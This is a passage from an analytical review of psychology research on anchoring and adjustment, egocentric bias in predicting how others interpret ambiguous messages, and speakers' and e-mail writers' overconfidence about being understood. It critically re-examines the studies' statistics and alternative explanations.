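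The sampling model can explain why rewards did little when anchors were plausible, without assuming that people reason about which way to adjust. If values on both sides of an anchor seem equally likely, people will accept steps in either direction about equally often, so extra steps won't take them far. The model does not easily explain the bobcat question, on which a reward moved estimates back toward 98.6°F, because extra steps should on average take an estimate further from its anchor, or at least no closer.

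Uncertainty is less useful for telling the rules apart, since both predict a larger anchoring effect when people know less. In the sampling model, a vague belief makes steps in the wrong direction easier to accept, and under the plausibility rule, it moves the edge of the plausible range closer to the anchor. The bus task used four delay distributions that differed only in spread, so its data might show how adjustment changes with uncertainty, but the article does not compare results across the four.

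The cost experiments don't clearly favour one rule either, since on both accounts, paying people for accuracy can make them search longer. We also don't know whether participants fine-tuned their number of steps. Lieder and colleagues point out that each cost had only two levels, so people may have just switched between a fast way of answering and a slow one.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* proposes that people stop adjusting because distant answers feel too extreme, and its supplementary experiment found that an anchor makes estimates far from it feel more extreme. If this were the only reason people stopped, the effect of the time cost would be harder to explain, because charging people for each second gives them no obvious reason to find a late departure more extreme. But people could both dislike extreme answers and want to save time.

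### Whether stopping early is irrational

People in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment seem irrational, because they let a random number influence their estimates about the United Nations. Lieder instead judges people by resource rationality, which means how well they use their limited time and mental capacity. By this standard, a quick, slightly biased answer to a trivial question may be rational, because spending an hour to remove the small bias would be a poor use of time.

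Evidence that people respond to penalties in the right direction isn't enough to show that they meet the standard. A driver who slows down in fog is reacting sensibly but may still be going too fast. In the bus task, participants should have stopped trying to be accurate when only time was penalized, yet their predictions still followed the true delay to some extent. They may have wanted to do the job properly, or clicking near a sensible time may have taken no longer than clicking at random. Both explanations are reasonable, but each adds something that the scoring rule leaves out. Lieder and colleagues also cite a separate technical report in which their model outperformed the alternatives, including Epley and Gilovich's account, and that comparison is more direct evidence about the theory than the slopes are.

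Large rewards are a harder test of the model. Suppose that accuracy becomes a hundred times more valuable in the earlier example, so that taking a step is only as bad as 0.015 minutes of error. The best number of steps then rises from 3 to 23, and the relative adjustment from 49 to over 99 per cent. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi on four biases, including anchoring, and raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. With the higher stakes, students took 40 per cent longer to answer, but their performance improved slightly or not at all, and none of the biases came close to disappearing.

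In the model, a person who takes enough steps should lose her bias toward the anchor even if her knowledge is vague, though her estimate may still be inaccurate. It is therefore a weak defence of the model to say that extra thought is useless when people have no more relevant knowledge to draw on. The defence is stronger if the anchor has also changed what she believes, for instance by bringing one-sided facts to mind, because more steps would then take her to a belief that is itself biased. Lieder accepts that both processes may operate, but if they do, only part of the anchoring effect comes from saving time.

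The model also overestimated the effect of money when Lieder and his co-authors fitted it to Simmons and colleagues' experiment with known and unknown directions. It predicted that the prize would reduce anchoring by 42 per cent, but the observed reduction was 8 per cent. The fit required the number of steps to increase from 5 to 1,000, while their fits to other experiments gave numbers such as 8, 17 and 29. Some of this variation is harmless, because many small steps can adjust an estimate as much as a few large ones. But it leaves the model with considerable freedom to match results after the fact.

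Even if people took the ideal number of adjustment steps, the whole process would not be rational if they started from a poor anchor. In ordinary conversation, a number in a question is often a useful clue, so starting from it can be sensible. Starting from a number chosen by spinning a wheel is much harder to defend. Lieder considers it an open question whether people's anchors are rational.

The philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends such models on other grounds. He compares them to Newton's theory of gravity, which helped astronomers discover Neptune because Uranus did not move as the theory predicted. Researchers can likewise work out what an ideal reasoner would do and treat each way people depart from it as a clue to a hidden limit on thinking. His argument, which uses anchoring as one of its examples, doesn't require people to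 turn out to be rational. But he concedes that many different limits could usually explain the same departure, and that a proposed limit should improve predictions beyond the results that first suggested it. For anchoring, researchers could estimate how much time or effort each step of adjustment takes a person in the bus task, then use that to predict how far the same person will adjust from 365 days on the Mars question.

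## Predicting how someone else will hear an ambiguous message

Someone who wonders how a friend will take a remark has usually already interpreted it one way, and that interpretation can serve as an egocentric anchor. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed that people adjust from this anchor in steps and stop at the first interpretation the other person could plausibly have, which would still resemble their own. Stopping at the first plausible answer would therefore explain egocentric bias, just as it explains why people's estimates of the year Washington was elected are too close to 1776.

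People's eyes and ears work in much the same way, so a person's own perception is usually a good first guess about someone else's. It becomes a poor guess when one person knows something the other doesn't, and Epley and colleagues created that situation in all five of their experiments.

### The message about the comedian

In Study 1, seventy students at the University of Chicago read twelve short stories about a man called Tom. In one of them, a friend named Gina urges Tom and another friend, Steve, to see a new comedian. Some students read that Tom loved the show, and others read that he hated it. All of them then heard the same recording of a message Tom leaves on Steve's answering machine, spoken in a fairly flat voice: "you have to see him yourself to believe how hilarious he really is". The message sounds sincere to a student who knows that Tom loved the show, and sarcastic to one who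 knows that he hated it.

Steve doesn't know what Tom thought of the show and hears only one recording, so his chance of taking it as sarcastic is the same whatever the students have read. Suppose students who know about a bad evening put that chance at 60 per cent and students who know about a good one put it at 30. At least one group must be wrong, whatever the true figure is. On the Mars question, by contrast, people's estimates may fall short because they have learned a wrong fact. The method can't show which group is wrong, though, and two groups that agree may both be mistaken.

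Thirty of the students judged whether Tom meant to be sarcastic, and the other 40 predicted whether the listener would take him that way. Epley and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0 and "no" as −1. Judgements of what Tom meant averaged 0.61 after bad experiences and −0.52 after good ones, a gap of 1.13. Predictions of the listener's reading averaged 0.34 and −0.27, a gap of 0.61. The correct gap for the predictions is zero, so if both groups understood the messages alike, the predictions moved 46 per cent of the way from 1.13 to zero. Students evidently realised that the listener would be less sure than they were, but underestimated the difference.

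Students who read about a bad evening also learned that Tom leaves sarcastic messages for his friends. If Steve knew this too, it would be reasonable to expect him to suspect sarcasm. Study 5 largely rules out this explanation, because participants predicted how 100 people would interpret the message, with no suggestion that those people knew Tom, and still showed the bias.

The more a story settled the students' own reading, the more it tended to shift the predictions, with a correlation of 0.70 across the twelve stories. People's own reading clearly influences what they expect of others. But the correlation would be just as high if people took some kind of average of their own reading and the listener's likely one, without gradually adjusting from one toward the other.

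An earlier experiment that Epley and colleagues recount provides evidence that people do consider other values. Gilovich and two co-authors had students put on an embarrassing T-shirt with a picture of the musician John Tesh or the rapper Vanilla Ice, then estimate how many people in the room could identify him. The wearers tended to guess too high, an error known as the spotlight effect. Afterwards, 73 per cent said they had considered another number before answering, and 72 per cent of those said it was higher than their final estimate. So about 53 per cent of all wearers remembered coming down from a higher number, as the account predicts, while 27 per cent remembered no other number. Someone who considers one higher number and then answers has adjusted, but not necessarily in a series of steps.

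### Answering within three seconds

In Study 2, a computer presented the same stories and messages to 96 students. A beep sounded right after the ambiguous phrase, and the students pressed a key to say whether an uninformed listener would hear sarcasm. Half were told to think carefully and take their time, while the others had to answer as soon as they could, within three seconds. The table shows the share of messages that students expected the listener to take as sarcastic.

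| Pace | After a bad experience | After a good experience | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 66% | 28% | 38 points |
| Unhurried | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

Hurrying made the students far more egocentric, but Röseler and colleagues found in their four experiments that time pressure did not change the anchoring effect. Those experiments gave people an anchor, whereas people who read Tom's story form their own interpretation, which they know the listener may not share. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that time matters when people generate the anchor themselves, although the students answered yes or no instead of estimating a quantity.

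The three-second limit probably had little effect. No student missed it, and the hurried students took about a second on average. They took 820 milliseconds to say that the listener would share their reading and 1,013 to say that the listener would not. A preference for one key can't explain the difference, because predicting a different reading meant pressing "no" after a bad experience and "yes" after a good one. Epley and colleagues attribute the extra fifth of a second to further adjustment. People may also be slower because they have to overrule their first answer, which could happen in a single step.

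The large gap could also arise without steps. Suppose hurried students gave their own reading on 35 per cent of the messages, without considering the listener, and answered the rest as the unhurried students did. If their own reading always followed the story, the gap would be 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 5, or about 38 points, which matches the hurried students' result. On this explanation, time pressure makes people skip the correction on only some messages. The experiment can't distinguish this from a shorter adjustment on every message, because each answer was only a yes or a no.

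The results for the unhurried students do not fit the account well. Their gap of 5 points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.31), so they showed no clear bias. Epley and colleagues suspect that the instruction to take their time led these students to adjust further than the students in Study 1, who had no instructions about pace. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. It also relies on the exception to the stopping rule, since someone who stops at the first plausible reading has no reason to continue just because there is time left.

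The unhurried students may not have understood the listener well, even though their answers showed no gap. Study 2 had dropped the "maybe" option, so students who couldn't decide had to choose "yes" or "no". Choosing at random would have produced about 50 per cent "yes" answers after both kinds of story, which is close to the actual result. Nobody played the messages to uninformed listeners to find out how many heard sarcasm.

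### Coke, Pepsi and a $50 prize

If adjusting takes effort, a reward should reduce egocentric bias, just as a time limit increases it. For Study 3, Epley and colleagues stopped 61 students outside a dining hall at the University of British Columbia and offered them a chocolate bar for tasting two colas. The students knew which cup held Coke and which held Pepsi. They then estimated what percentage of tasters would identify the drinks correctly without being told which was which. Before estimating, 31 of the students learned that the most accurate estimate would win a $50 gift certificate.

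People who know which drink is which tend to think the difference is obvious. In a pilot test, 85 per cent of 27 informed students believed they could have told the colas apart unaided, but only half of 32 uninformed students did so. In the main experiment, students who were not offered a prize estimated that 64.8 per cent of uninformed tasters would succeed, while those who were offered one estimated 54.4 per cent, a difference of about 0.67 standard deviations. The prize did not make students doubt their own sense of taste, since 84 per cent of those who could win it said they tasted a difference, compared with 79 per cent of the others.

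This fits other evidence that rewards make people adjust further when they know which way to adjust. The students could be fairly sure that uninformed tasters would do worse than they felt they had done themselves, so they did not have the doubts about direction that Simmons and colleagues found with many provided anchors.

But the correct answer is also unusually easy to reach in another way. A person who tastes no difference between two drinks still has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the right one. Someone who thinks that 30 per cent of tasters can tell the colas apart and the rest will guess should answer 65 per cent, and someone who thinks that only 9 per cent can tell should answer about 54. The prize may have prompted students to remember that tasters can guess, which would bring their answers close to 50 per cent in a single step.

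The difference between the groups is more certain than the claim that unpaid students overestimated the success rate. Epley and colleagues compared the estimates with a rate of 50 per cent as though it were exact, but it came from only 32 tasters, so its margin of error is about 17 points either way. If 60 per cent of students can distinguish the drinks, the unpaid group's average was the more accurate one.

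### A song played backwards

In Study 4, Epley and colleagues used the head movements from the earlier number experiments in a judgement about other people. A section of Queen's song "Another One Bites the Dust" is supposed to contain the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana" when played in reverse. Hardly anyone notices the words unprompted, but they are easy to hear if you know what to listen for. The researchers told roughly half of 53 Cornell students about the phrase and played them the reversed section three times. The other students heard it once with no hint.

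Of the informed students, 88 per cent said they heard the phrase. None of the uninformed students did, even though they had learned what it was by the time they answered. All the students then estimated how many of 100 fellow students would hear it without any information. While estimating, they either nodded or shook their heads, having been told that they were testing headphones.

| | Nodding | Shaking |
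|---|---|---|
| Students told about the phrase beforehand | 55% | 44% |
| Students not told beforehand | 16% | 28% |

Students who had heard the phrase should start near 100 per cent and adjust downward. Students who had heard only noise should start near zero and adjust upward, because the experimenter had just told them that some people do hear it. If nodding makes people accept an early value, it should raise the first group's estimates and lower the second group's, and it did. This is a better test than the one with Washington's election, because a general tendency to give higher numbers while nodding couldn't produce opposite effects in the two groups. The head movements also didn't change how clearly students said they had heard the phrase, which counts against the idea that nodding made them surer of their own perception.

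The evidence is weak. The difference between the two patterns only just reached significance (*p* ≈ 0.048), and neither effect was significant by itself (*p* = 0.18 for the informed students and 0.12 for the others). With only about 13 students in each of the four groups, the experiment would usually detect a difference between two groups only if it were at least about 1.1 standard deviations, roughly twice what Epley and colleagues observed.

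The uninformed students also show that adjusting away from one's own perception can make a prediction worse. None of them had heard the phrase, so zero was an excellent estimate for other students in their position. Those who shook their heads gave estimates furthest from zero and were the least accurate. Egocentric bias is an error only if the other person's perception differs from one's own, and these students expected a difference where there was hardly any.

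### Answers at the edge of the range

None of these four experiments shows why people stop adjusting. Study 5 tested the stopping rule by comparing predictions with plausible ranges, as Epley and Gilovich did for numerical estimates. In it, 78 Harvard students read ten of Tom's messages as e-mails and imagined that 100 people had read each one. Forty estimated what percentage would take each message as sincere, and the other 38 gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. About half of each group had to answer within three seconds.

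| Background and pace | Average prediction of sincere readings | Average plausible range | Middle of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad experience, unhurried | 60.8% | 59.3% to 73.2% | 66.2% |
| Good experience, unhurried | 78.1% | 64.1% to 78.3% | 71.2% |
| Bad experience, hurried | 44.3% | 58.6% to 73.1% | 65.8% |
| Good experience, hurried | 83.1% | 65.0% to 78.2% | 71.6% |

A student who knows that Tom had a bad time reads his e-mail as sarcastic, so her anchor is near the bottom of the scale and she should adjust upward until she reaches the first plausible value, about 59 per cent. The average prediction was 60.8. A student who knows that he had a good time should adjust downward from the top of the scale and stop at about 78 per cent, and the average prediction was 78.1. The average predictions were therefore 11 per cent and 1 per cent of the way into the range of plausible values,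 measured from the edge nearest the anchor.

The two unhurried ranges overlap almost completely. Changing the background moved the ranges by only about 5 points but the predictions by more than 17. If students had answered from the middle of their ranges, their predictions would have differed by only about 5 points, and most of the bias would have disappeared. Most of the error in the table therefore comes from where people stopped adjusting, since the ranges they considered plausible were much less egocentric than their answers.

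The small sample also weakens this result, since only 18 unhurried students gave predictions and 19 gave ranges. Epley and colleagues note that neither prediction differed significantly from the near edge of its range. But the published tests imply margins of error around 10 points, and the middle of each range was only 7 points from that edge, so neither prediction alone rules out the middle. Comparing the 17-point gap between the predictions with the 5-point gap between the middles is more informative, and a rough calculation from the published statistics gives a *p*-value of about 0.03.

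Different students gave the predictions and the ranges, which kept one answer from influencing the other, but nobody knows where any student's prediction lay within her own range. An average at the edge of the range can come from a mixture of people who adjust fully and a few who don't adjust at all. For example, if eleven out of every twelve predictions after a bad experience had been 66 per cent, the middle of the range, and the twelfth had been zero, the average would have been just under 61.

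The hurried students' predictions pose a more basic problem. After a bad experience, they predicted that 44.3 per cent would take the message as sincere, 14 points below the lowest value that other hurried students considered plausible. Someone who stops at the first plausible value should never answer outside the plausible range. Epley and colleagues conclude that time pressure lowers people's standard for accepting a value while they adjust, but doesn't change the range they would state if asked. This may be true, but then an answer outside the stated range no longer counts against the idea that people stop at the first plausible value, and an answer at the edge of the range is weaker evidence for it.

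### Giving one's own reading too much weight

A simpler explanation of egocentric bias involves no adjustment in steps. A person has two pieces of information, her own reading and the fact that the listener lacks the background, and she combines them but gives her own reading too much weight. In symbols, her prediction is

*w* × own reading + (1 − *w*) × listener's likely reading,

where *w* is the weight on her own reading, which ought to be zero. All the results of the first three experiments could come from such a formula if time pressure raises *w* and a prize lowers it.

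Epley and colleagues argue that Study 5 rules this out. They reason that people would use the same formula for their prediction as for the highest and lowest plausible values. Too much weight on one's own reading would then shift the whole range along with the prediction, which would stay roughly in the middle. This argument works against a formula with a single fixed weight, which would put the prediction equally far up the range after both kinds of story. The unhurried predictions instead lay 11 per cent of the way up the range after a bad experience and 99 per cent after a good one.

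The weak point is the assumption that people give their own reading equal weight in both tasks. To name a highest and a lowest value, they must imagine readers who take the message in different ways, which may make them rely less on their own reading than when they give a single number. A formula that lets the weight differ between tasks fits the averages quite well. Suppose students' own reading was 0 per cent sincere after a bad experience and 100 per cent after a good one. The gap between their predictions in the two cases then equals 100 × *w*, where *w* is the weight on their own reading. This makes *w* about 0.17 for unhurried predictions and 0.39 for hurried ones, but only about 0.05 for the ranges.

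The formula also gives the percentage that students would have predicted if they had ignored their own reading. For the unhurried predictions it is 73.5 per cent, since 0.83 × 73.5 is about 61, and adding 17 points for students who read the message as sincere gives 78. For the hurried predictions it is 72.4 per cent. The two figures could have differed widely, but they are close enough that all four predictions can be explained by a single estimate that about 73 per cent of uninformed people would read the messages as sincere. This agreement is only suggestive, because the calculation depends on students having had no doubts about their own reading, which Epley and colleagues did not measure in Study 5.

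The time-pressure results make it harder to defend the assumption that the weights are equal in both tasks. Hurrying changed people's predictions but not their ranges, so Epley and colleagues themselves infer that people produce the two by very different mental processes. If so, there is no reason to expect the same weights in both. Study 5 therefore rules out the simplest form of misweighting, but not a version in which the weight depends on the task and the time available.

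This rival resembles the "constraint-based" accounts that *Lifting the curse of knowing* (Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues, 2021) describes as the main alternative in research on conversation. In these accounts, people use their own and the other person's perspective at the same time, and the situation determines how much each counts. In the anchoring account, people start with their own perspective and bring in the other person's later, if at all. Averages like those in Study 5 can't show the order in which people consider the two perspectives, so researchers have also tracked people's eyes as they follow instructions to move objects.

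### Repeating the sarcasm experiment

Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues repeated and extended Study 1 in *Can the curse of knowing be lifted?* (2020) and found the same general pattern. Participants said what the listener knew about Tom's experience before predicting how the listener would take a message. Those who wrongly thought the listener knew the background learned of their mistake. Participants' own knowledge still influenced their predictions.

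The same group had already repeated the 1994 experiment by Keysar on which Study 1 was based. In *The Curse of Knowing* (Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues, 2018), 229 employees of a Dutch financial institution, aged 27 to 65, read e-mails from Tom to a colleague called Maartje. In one, he thanks her for recommending a restaurant, which he calls "marvelous, just marvelous". The employees rated how Maartje would take each message and what Tom had meant, from 1 (very sincere) to 7 (very sarcastic).

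When Tom had a bad experience, the employees rated his intention at 5.33 on average, and when he had a good one, at 1.75, a gap of 3.58. Their predictions of Maartje's reading were 3.07 and 2.11, a gap of 0.96. They had therefore covered 73 per cent of the distance from their own reading, compared with 46 per cent among the Chicago students, although the different scales make the figures hard to compare. Even after a bad experience, the average prediction was on the sincere side of the scale. The employees did not generally believe that Maartje would hear sarcasm, but they expected her to hear somewhat more of it than if Tom had enjoyed his meal.

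Half of the employees first did an exercise meant to make them think about Maartje. They read that she climbs mountains and loves nature, then chose a magazine, a charity and two outings for her. The exercise made no difference to their predictions. This isn't surprising, because knowing her tastes doesn't help in judging how she will read an e-mail. The 2020 experiment is more informative, because its participants had to think about exactly what the listener did and didn't know.

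Reminding people that the listener lacked the background did not help, which suggests that they were not biased because they had forgotten it. This result fits the anchoring account, in which people know that they must adjust but stop too soon, and it fits the weighting account equally well. A third possibility is that people who know Tom was miserable can no longer tell how the message sounds without that knowledge. They might have no good way of working out what Steve hears, even if they know he is uninformed, want to be accurate and have plenty of time.

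The feedback experiments in *Lifting the curse of knowing* lend some support to this last idea. Some participants learned whether each prediction was right, while others read how the listener had interpreted the message. Both kinds of feedback led people to correct the prediction they had just made, but only reading the listener's interpretation reduced the bias in later predictions. Reading about listeners who take Tom at his word shows people how the message comes across, which they can't learn from their own interpretation however far they adjust.

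Private knowledge seems to affect readers even when no one asks them for a prediction. Damen and colleagues recount that in 2005 Weingartner and Klin used a version of the restaurant story in which a man called David e-mails his praise to a colleague, June. Readers who knew that the meal had been miserable slowed down at a sentence saying that June thought David had really liked the restaurant. They may have expected June to share their view, or they may have slowed down because the sentence clashed with what they knew about the meal.

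The other four experiments seem to have no published replications. The evidence that the bias exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the effects of the cola prize, the head movements or the stopping rule. Study 5 is most worth repeating, with several hundred participants instead of 78 and with some of them giving both a prediction and a range.

### Response times and other people's attitudes

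If people judge someone else's attitude by starting from their own and adjusting in steps, larger adjustments should take longer. Tamir and Mitchell (2013) tested this in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*, with three studies in which participants judged another person's attitudes and reported their own. For example, a participant who rates her own liking for camping at 5 out of 5 has to adjust by one point if she thinks the other person would say 4, and by three points if she thinks they would say 2. Judgements did take longer the more the two ratings differed. In an earlier brain-imaging study from 2010, Tamir and Mitchell had found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about oneself and others, also rose with this difference.

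Serial adjustment predicts both results, but neither measures the individual steps of adjustment. Some questions about another person are harder than others. A participant who has no idea whether someone likes camping will think for longer and then guess, and a guess is more likely to differ from her own rating than a confident judgement about someone she considers similar to herself. Difficulty alone could therefore explain why slower answers differ more from participants' own ratings, and the brain activity could reflect the same difficulty.

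In the 2013 studies, the link appeared only when participants judged people similar to themselves. The anchoring account should predict this if people start from their own views only when those views seem relevant, as Epley and colleagues suggested in 2004. A logger who wants to know what an environmentalist thinks may draw on a stereotype of environmentalists instead of starting from his own views. People on opposite sides of a dispute tend to overestimate how much they differ. The anchoring account should apply to Tom's messages, because nothing in the stories suggests that Steve is a different sort of person from the reader.

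Epley and colleagues had also expected the account to apply less to family and close friends, whose views people already know. Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023) tested this in eight experiments in *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others* and concluded that people do start from themselves when they judge people they know. People may also start from someone other than themselves. In *We Readily Anchor Upon Others*, participants judged someone who resembled a person close to them, such as a partner or friend. They took longer the more their answer for the new person differed from their answer for the person they were close to, which suggests that people can anchor on whoever seems the best model.

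Time pressure has produced a similar pattern in judgements about politics. According to *Ideological Differences in Anchoring and Adjustment During Social Inferences*, when liberals and conservatives in the United States had to answer quickly, they assumed equally often that people on their own side agreed with them. With enough time, liberals assumed less agreement than conservatives did. This fits the idea that both groups start from their own opinions and liberals then adjust further. The liberals' slower answers weren't necessarily more accurate, because people can adjust too far and assume too little agreement.

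## How clear e-mail writers think they are

Someone who e-mails a sarcastic remark is in much the same position as the students who predicted how Steve would take Tom's message, except that she wrote the message. She knows she is joking and probably hears the joke in her own voice, but her reader sees only the words. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on whether writers allow for this. The messages had real recipients, so the researchers could compare what writers expected with what readers understood, which the experiments with Tom's messages did not do.

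### Sarcasm by e-mail and by voice

In the first experiment, students e-mailed each other statements that were either sarcastic or serious, and the recipients had to say which. Writers expected recipients to be right about 97 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was about 84 per cent. The writers usually conveyed their tone, but they underestimated how often they would be misread.

The second experiment compared e-mail with recorded speech. People expected their partners to identify the tone about 78 per cent of the time in both cases. Listeners identified it 73 per cent of the time, but e-mail readers managed only 56 per cent, when guessing would have given them 50. Recipients thought they had been right about 90 per cent of the time, whether they had heard the statement or read it.

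Readers did much worse in this experiment than in the first, so neither figure can represent e-mail in general. How often readers recognize sarcasm must depend on the remark and on how hard the writer tries to signal it. But in both experiments, the writers overestimated how often readers would understand them.

The experiment shows that people made no allowance for losing their tone of voice, but it doesn't show whether they reached their prediction of 78 per cent by adjusting from 100. If writers start from the feeling that their meaning is obvious, their anchor is 100 per cent. On that assumption, those who used e-mail came down 22 points when they should have come down 44, a relative adjustment of 50 per cent. The people who spoke also came down 22 points, but for them that was 81 per cent of the distance. The two groups made the same prediction, so their relative adjustments differ only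 because the correct answers did.

The third experiment tested anger and sadness as well as sarcasm and seriousness, and people communicated face to face as well as by e-mail and voice. People were again more overconfident when they wrote than when they spoke.

### Reading a joke in the wrong voice

People overrate themselves at many things, so showing that e-mail writers are overconfident does little to explain why. In the last two experiments, Kruger and colleagues therefore changed what the sender privately experienced but kept the reader's words the same.

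In the fourth experiment, writers read their messages aloud, either in a tone that matched the meaning or in one that didn't, such as reading a sarcastic remark as if it were sincere. Writers whose tone didn't match were less overconfident than those whose tone did. Both groups knew exactly what they meant, so that knowledge can't explain the difference. Apparently the egocentric anchor was at least partly how the message sounded in the writer's head, so changing the sound changed the starting point.

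Reading a remark in the wrong tone could also teach the writer that her words are ambiguous. She may never have noticed that the sentence works equally well as a sincere one until she hears herself say it that way. Her lower prediction would then come from this discovery rather than from a different starting point. Having all the writers hear both versions, and varying which one they heard last, would help to separate the two explanations.

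In the fifth experiment, some participants saw a joke performed before they e-mailed it, while others only read it. Those who had seen the performance expected their readers to find the joke funnier, although the readers would receive only the text. As with the different accounts of Tom's evening, any effect on the prediction must come from the sender's own experience. But a performance can also be evidence about the joke, because a sender who hears an audience laugh has some reason to think that other people will laugh too.

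Together these two experiments are good evidence that people start from, or at least lean on, their own experience of a message. But they can't show whether senders adjust too little from that experience or simply give it too much weight.

### Speakers and the people who overhear them

Three years earlier, Keysar and Henly had found that people were overconfident even when they could use their voices. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), they asked speakers to read ambiguous sentences aloud and convey one particular meaning. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, 40 pairs of people worked through 16 sentences. Twelve had ambiguous grammar, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. The other four contained an ambiguous word, such as "banks". After each sentence the speaker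 turned away so that the listener's face would not reveal the answer.

Speakers thought they had been understood 72 per cent of the time, but the true figure was 61 per cent. The essay *Illusion of Transparency* adds that speakers thought they had been understood in 46 per cent of the cases where listeners misunderstood them, and doubted it in only 12 per cent of the cases where listeners understood. The Chicago Maroon reports instead that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46 per cent of the time. That can't be right, because the other figures imply they were wrong about a quarter of the time. Listeners misunderstood in 39 per cent of all cases, and speakers failed to notice in 46 per cent of those, which is 18 per cent of the total. In another 54 per cent of all cases, speakers correctly thought they had been understood. Together these make up the 72 per cent,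 and 18 is a quarter of 72.

Even the 11-point gap between 72 and 61 does not necessarily show overconfidence, because speakers judged each sentence as either understood or not. A speaker who correctly thinks that every sentence has a 61 per cent chance of being understood should answer "understood" each time, since that is the more likely outcome. She would then predict that 100 per cent of her sentences were understood without being overconfident.

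The comparison with overhearers is therefore more useful. Another 37 people learned the intended meanings, listened to recordings of the speakers and judged whether the listeners had understood. They put the success rate at 56 per cent, slightly below the actual rate. So people who knew what the speaker meant, but had not done the speaking, did not overestimate how often listeners understood.

This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the egocentric account, in which knowing a meaning makes it seem obvious. The account fits the voicing experiment better. A speaker knows that she paused after "man" and remembers the pause as obvious, while the overhearer hears only a faint pause on the recording. Keysar and Henly suggested this explanation and two others. Speaking may take up attention that the speaker needs to judge the result, and people may overrate outcomes they feel they control,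 as when they prefer lottery tickets whose numbers they picked.

Schonwald reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* that speakers overestimated their clarity more with ambiguous grammar than with ambiguous words. This favours the explanation based on pauses and stress. A well-placed pause can show who has the gun, but intonation can't show whether "letter" means a character or something in the post. If speaking were simply distracting, it should have affected both kinds of sentence.

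Yet the students who judged Tom's messages had not spoken them either, and their knowledge still influenced their predictions. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Epley and colleagues compared people with opposite knowledge, so any general optimism or pessimism about listeners cancelled out. Keysar and Henly's overhearers all knew the intended meaning, so any pessimism about how well listeners pick up intonation could have hidden an egocentric bias. Comparing them with overhearers who had learned the wrong meaning would have revealed any such bias.

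### Friends, spouses and angry e-mails

In *Overconfidence at the Keyboard*, Riordan and Trichtinger (2016) ran three experiments on emotion in e-mails, varying the relationship between writer and reader and how much context was available. Both writers and readers were highly confident, more so than their accuracy justified. Writers trusted friends more than strangers to interpret their e-mails correctly, but friends were no more accurate.

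In Medical Xpress' *Friends are no better than strangers in accurately identifying emotion* (2016), Riordan comments that readers can tell that a writer is angry but not how angry. A reader who mistakes fury for mild annoyance has identified the right emotion but may still reply in a way that makes things worse. Recipients in Kruger and colleagues' first two experiments could not make that kind of mistake, because they chose only between sarcastic and serious.

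Speech shows the same pattern. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) asked people to use ambiguous phrases to convey particular meanings to a friend or spouse and to strangers. Speakers overestimated their success more with friends and spouses than with strangers. According to UChicago News' *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds*, the experiment with friends involved 60 students at Williams College and repeated the pattern found with married couples.

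Savitsky and colleagues think that people keep track of a stranger's perspective because they know they must, but "let down their guard" with a friend. In terms of anchoring, a speaker would start from her own perspective in both cases and adjust less for her husband. This is one of the few findings in this area that bear on how much people adjust as well as where they start. However, a woman who believes that her husband understands her better than strangers do will predict more success with him even if she considers his perspective just as carefully as theirs. She may be right about most of what they discuss at home, even if she is wrong about ambiguous phrases in a laboratory.

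### Speaking Chinese to Americans

If people adjust for what their listener lacks, the adjustment should be easiest to see when the listener doesn't speak the language. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) tested 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers sitting back to back. In each of 12 rounds, the speaker tried to convey one of four meanings by saying an ambiguous phrase. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express suspicion of an affair, suspicion of a planned surprise, anger at someone half an hour late, or ordinary interest. The listener saw the four meanings and chose one, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

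Speakers then judged whether their partner had understood, and whether someone who knew no Chinese would have understood from a recording. Later, 120 Americans listened to the recordings with the phrases and meanings in English.

*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) used a similar task to compare listeners' confidence in languages close to and far from their own. The table gives the results of both studies.

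| Listeners | Language they heard | Actually right | Thought they were right | Speakers' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers (Lau and colleagues) | Mandarin | 44% | 85% | 70% |
| Americans (Lau and colleagues) | Mandarin | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| Italians (Ren and colleagues) | Spanish | 40% | 80% | not asked |
| Italians (Ren and colleagues) | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | 54% | not asked |
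| Mandarin speakers (Ren and colleagues) | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 30% | 83% | not asked |
| Mandarin speakers (Ren and colleagues) | Spanish | 32% | 77% | not asked |
| Spaniards (Ren and colleagues) | Spanish | 42% | 89% | not asked |

The overestimates are much larger than Keysar and Henly's, and the yes-or-no format is less of a problem for them. When the chance of success is below half, "not understood" is usually the better guess, so a well-calibrated speaker would tend to underestimate their success.

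The speakers predicted 20 points less success with Americans than with Chinese listeners, but the actual difference was only 9 points. They overestimated their success by 26 points with Chinese listeners and by 15 with Americans. If anything, they allowed too much for the language barrier, although Lau and colleagues conclude that they were not sensitive enough to it. Their error was to overestimate how much their tone of voice conveyed to anybody, which again suggests that they heard cues in their own voices that others missed. Their tone did convey something, since the Americans beat chance without understanding a word.

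The e-mail writers made no allowance at all for their readers not hearing their voices. The contrast with the Mandarin speakers may come from how the question was asked. Each Mandarin speaker judged the Chinese listener and then the foreign one after every phrase, so the difference between the two listeners was hard to overlook.

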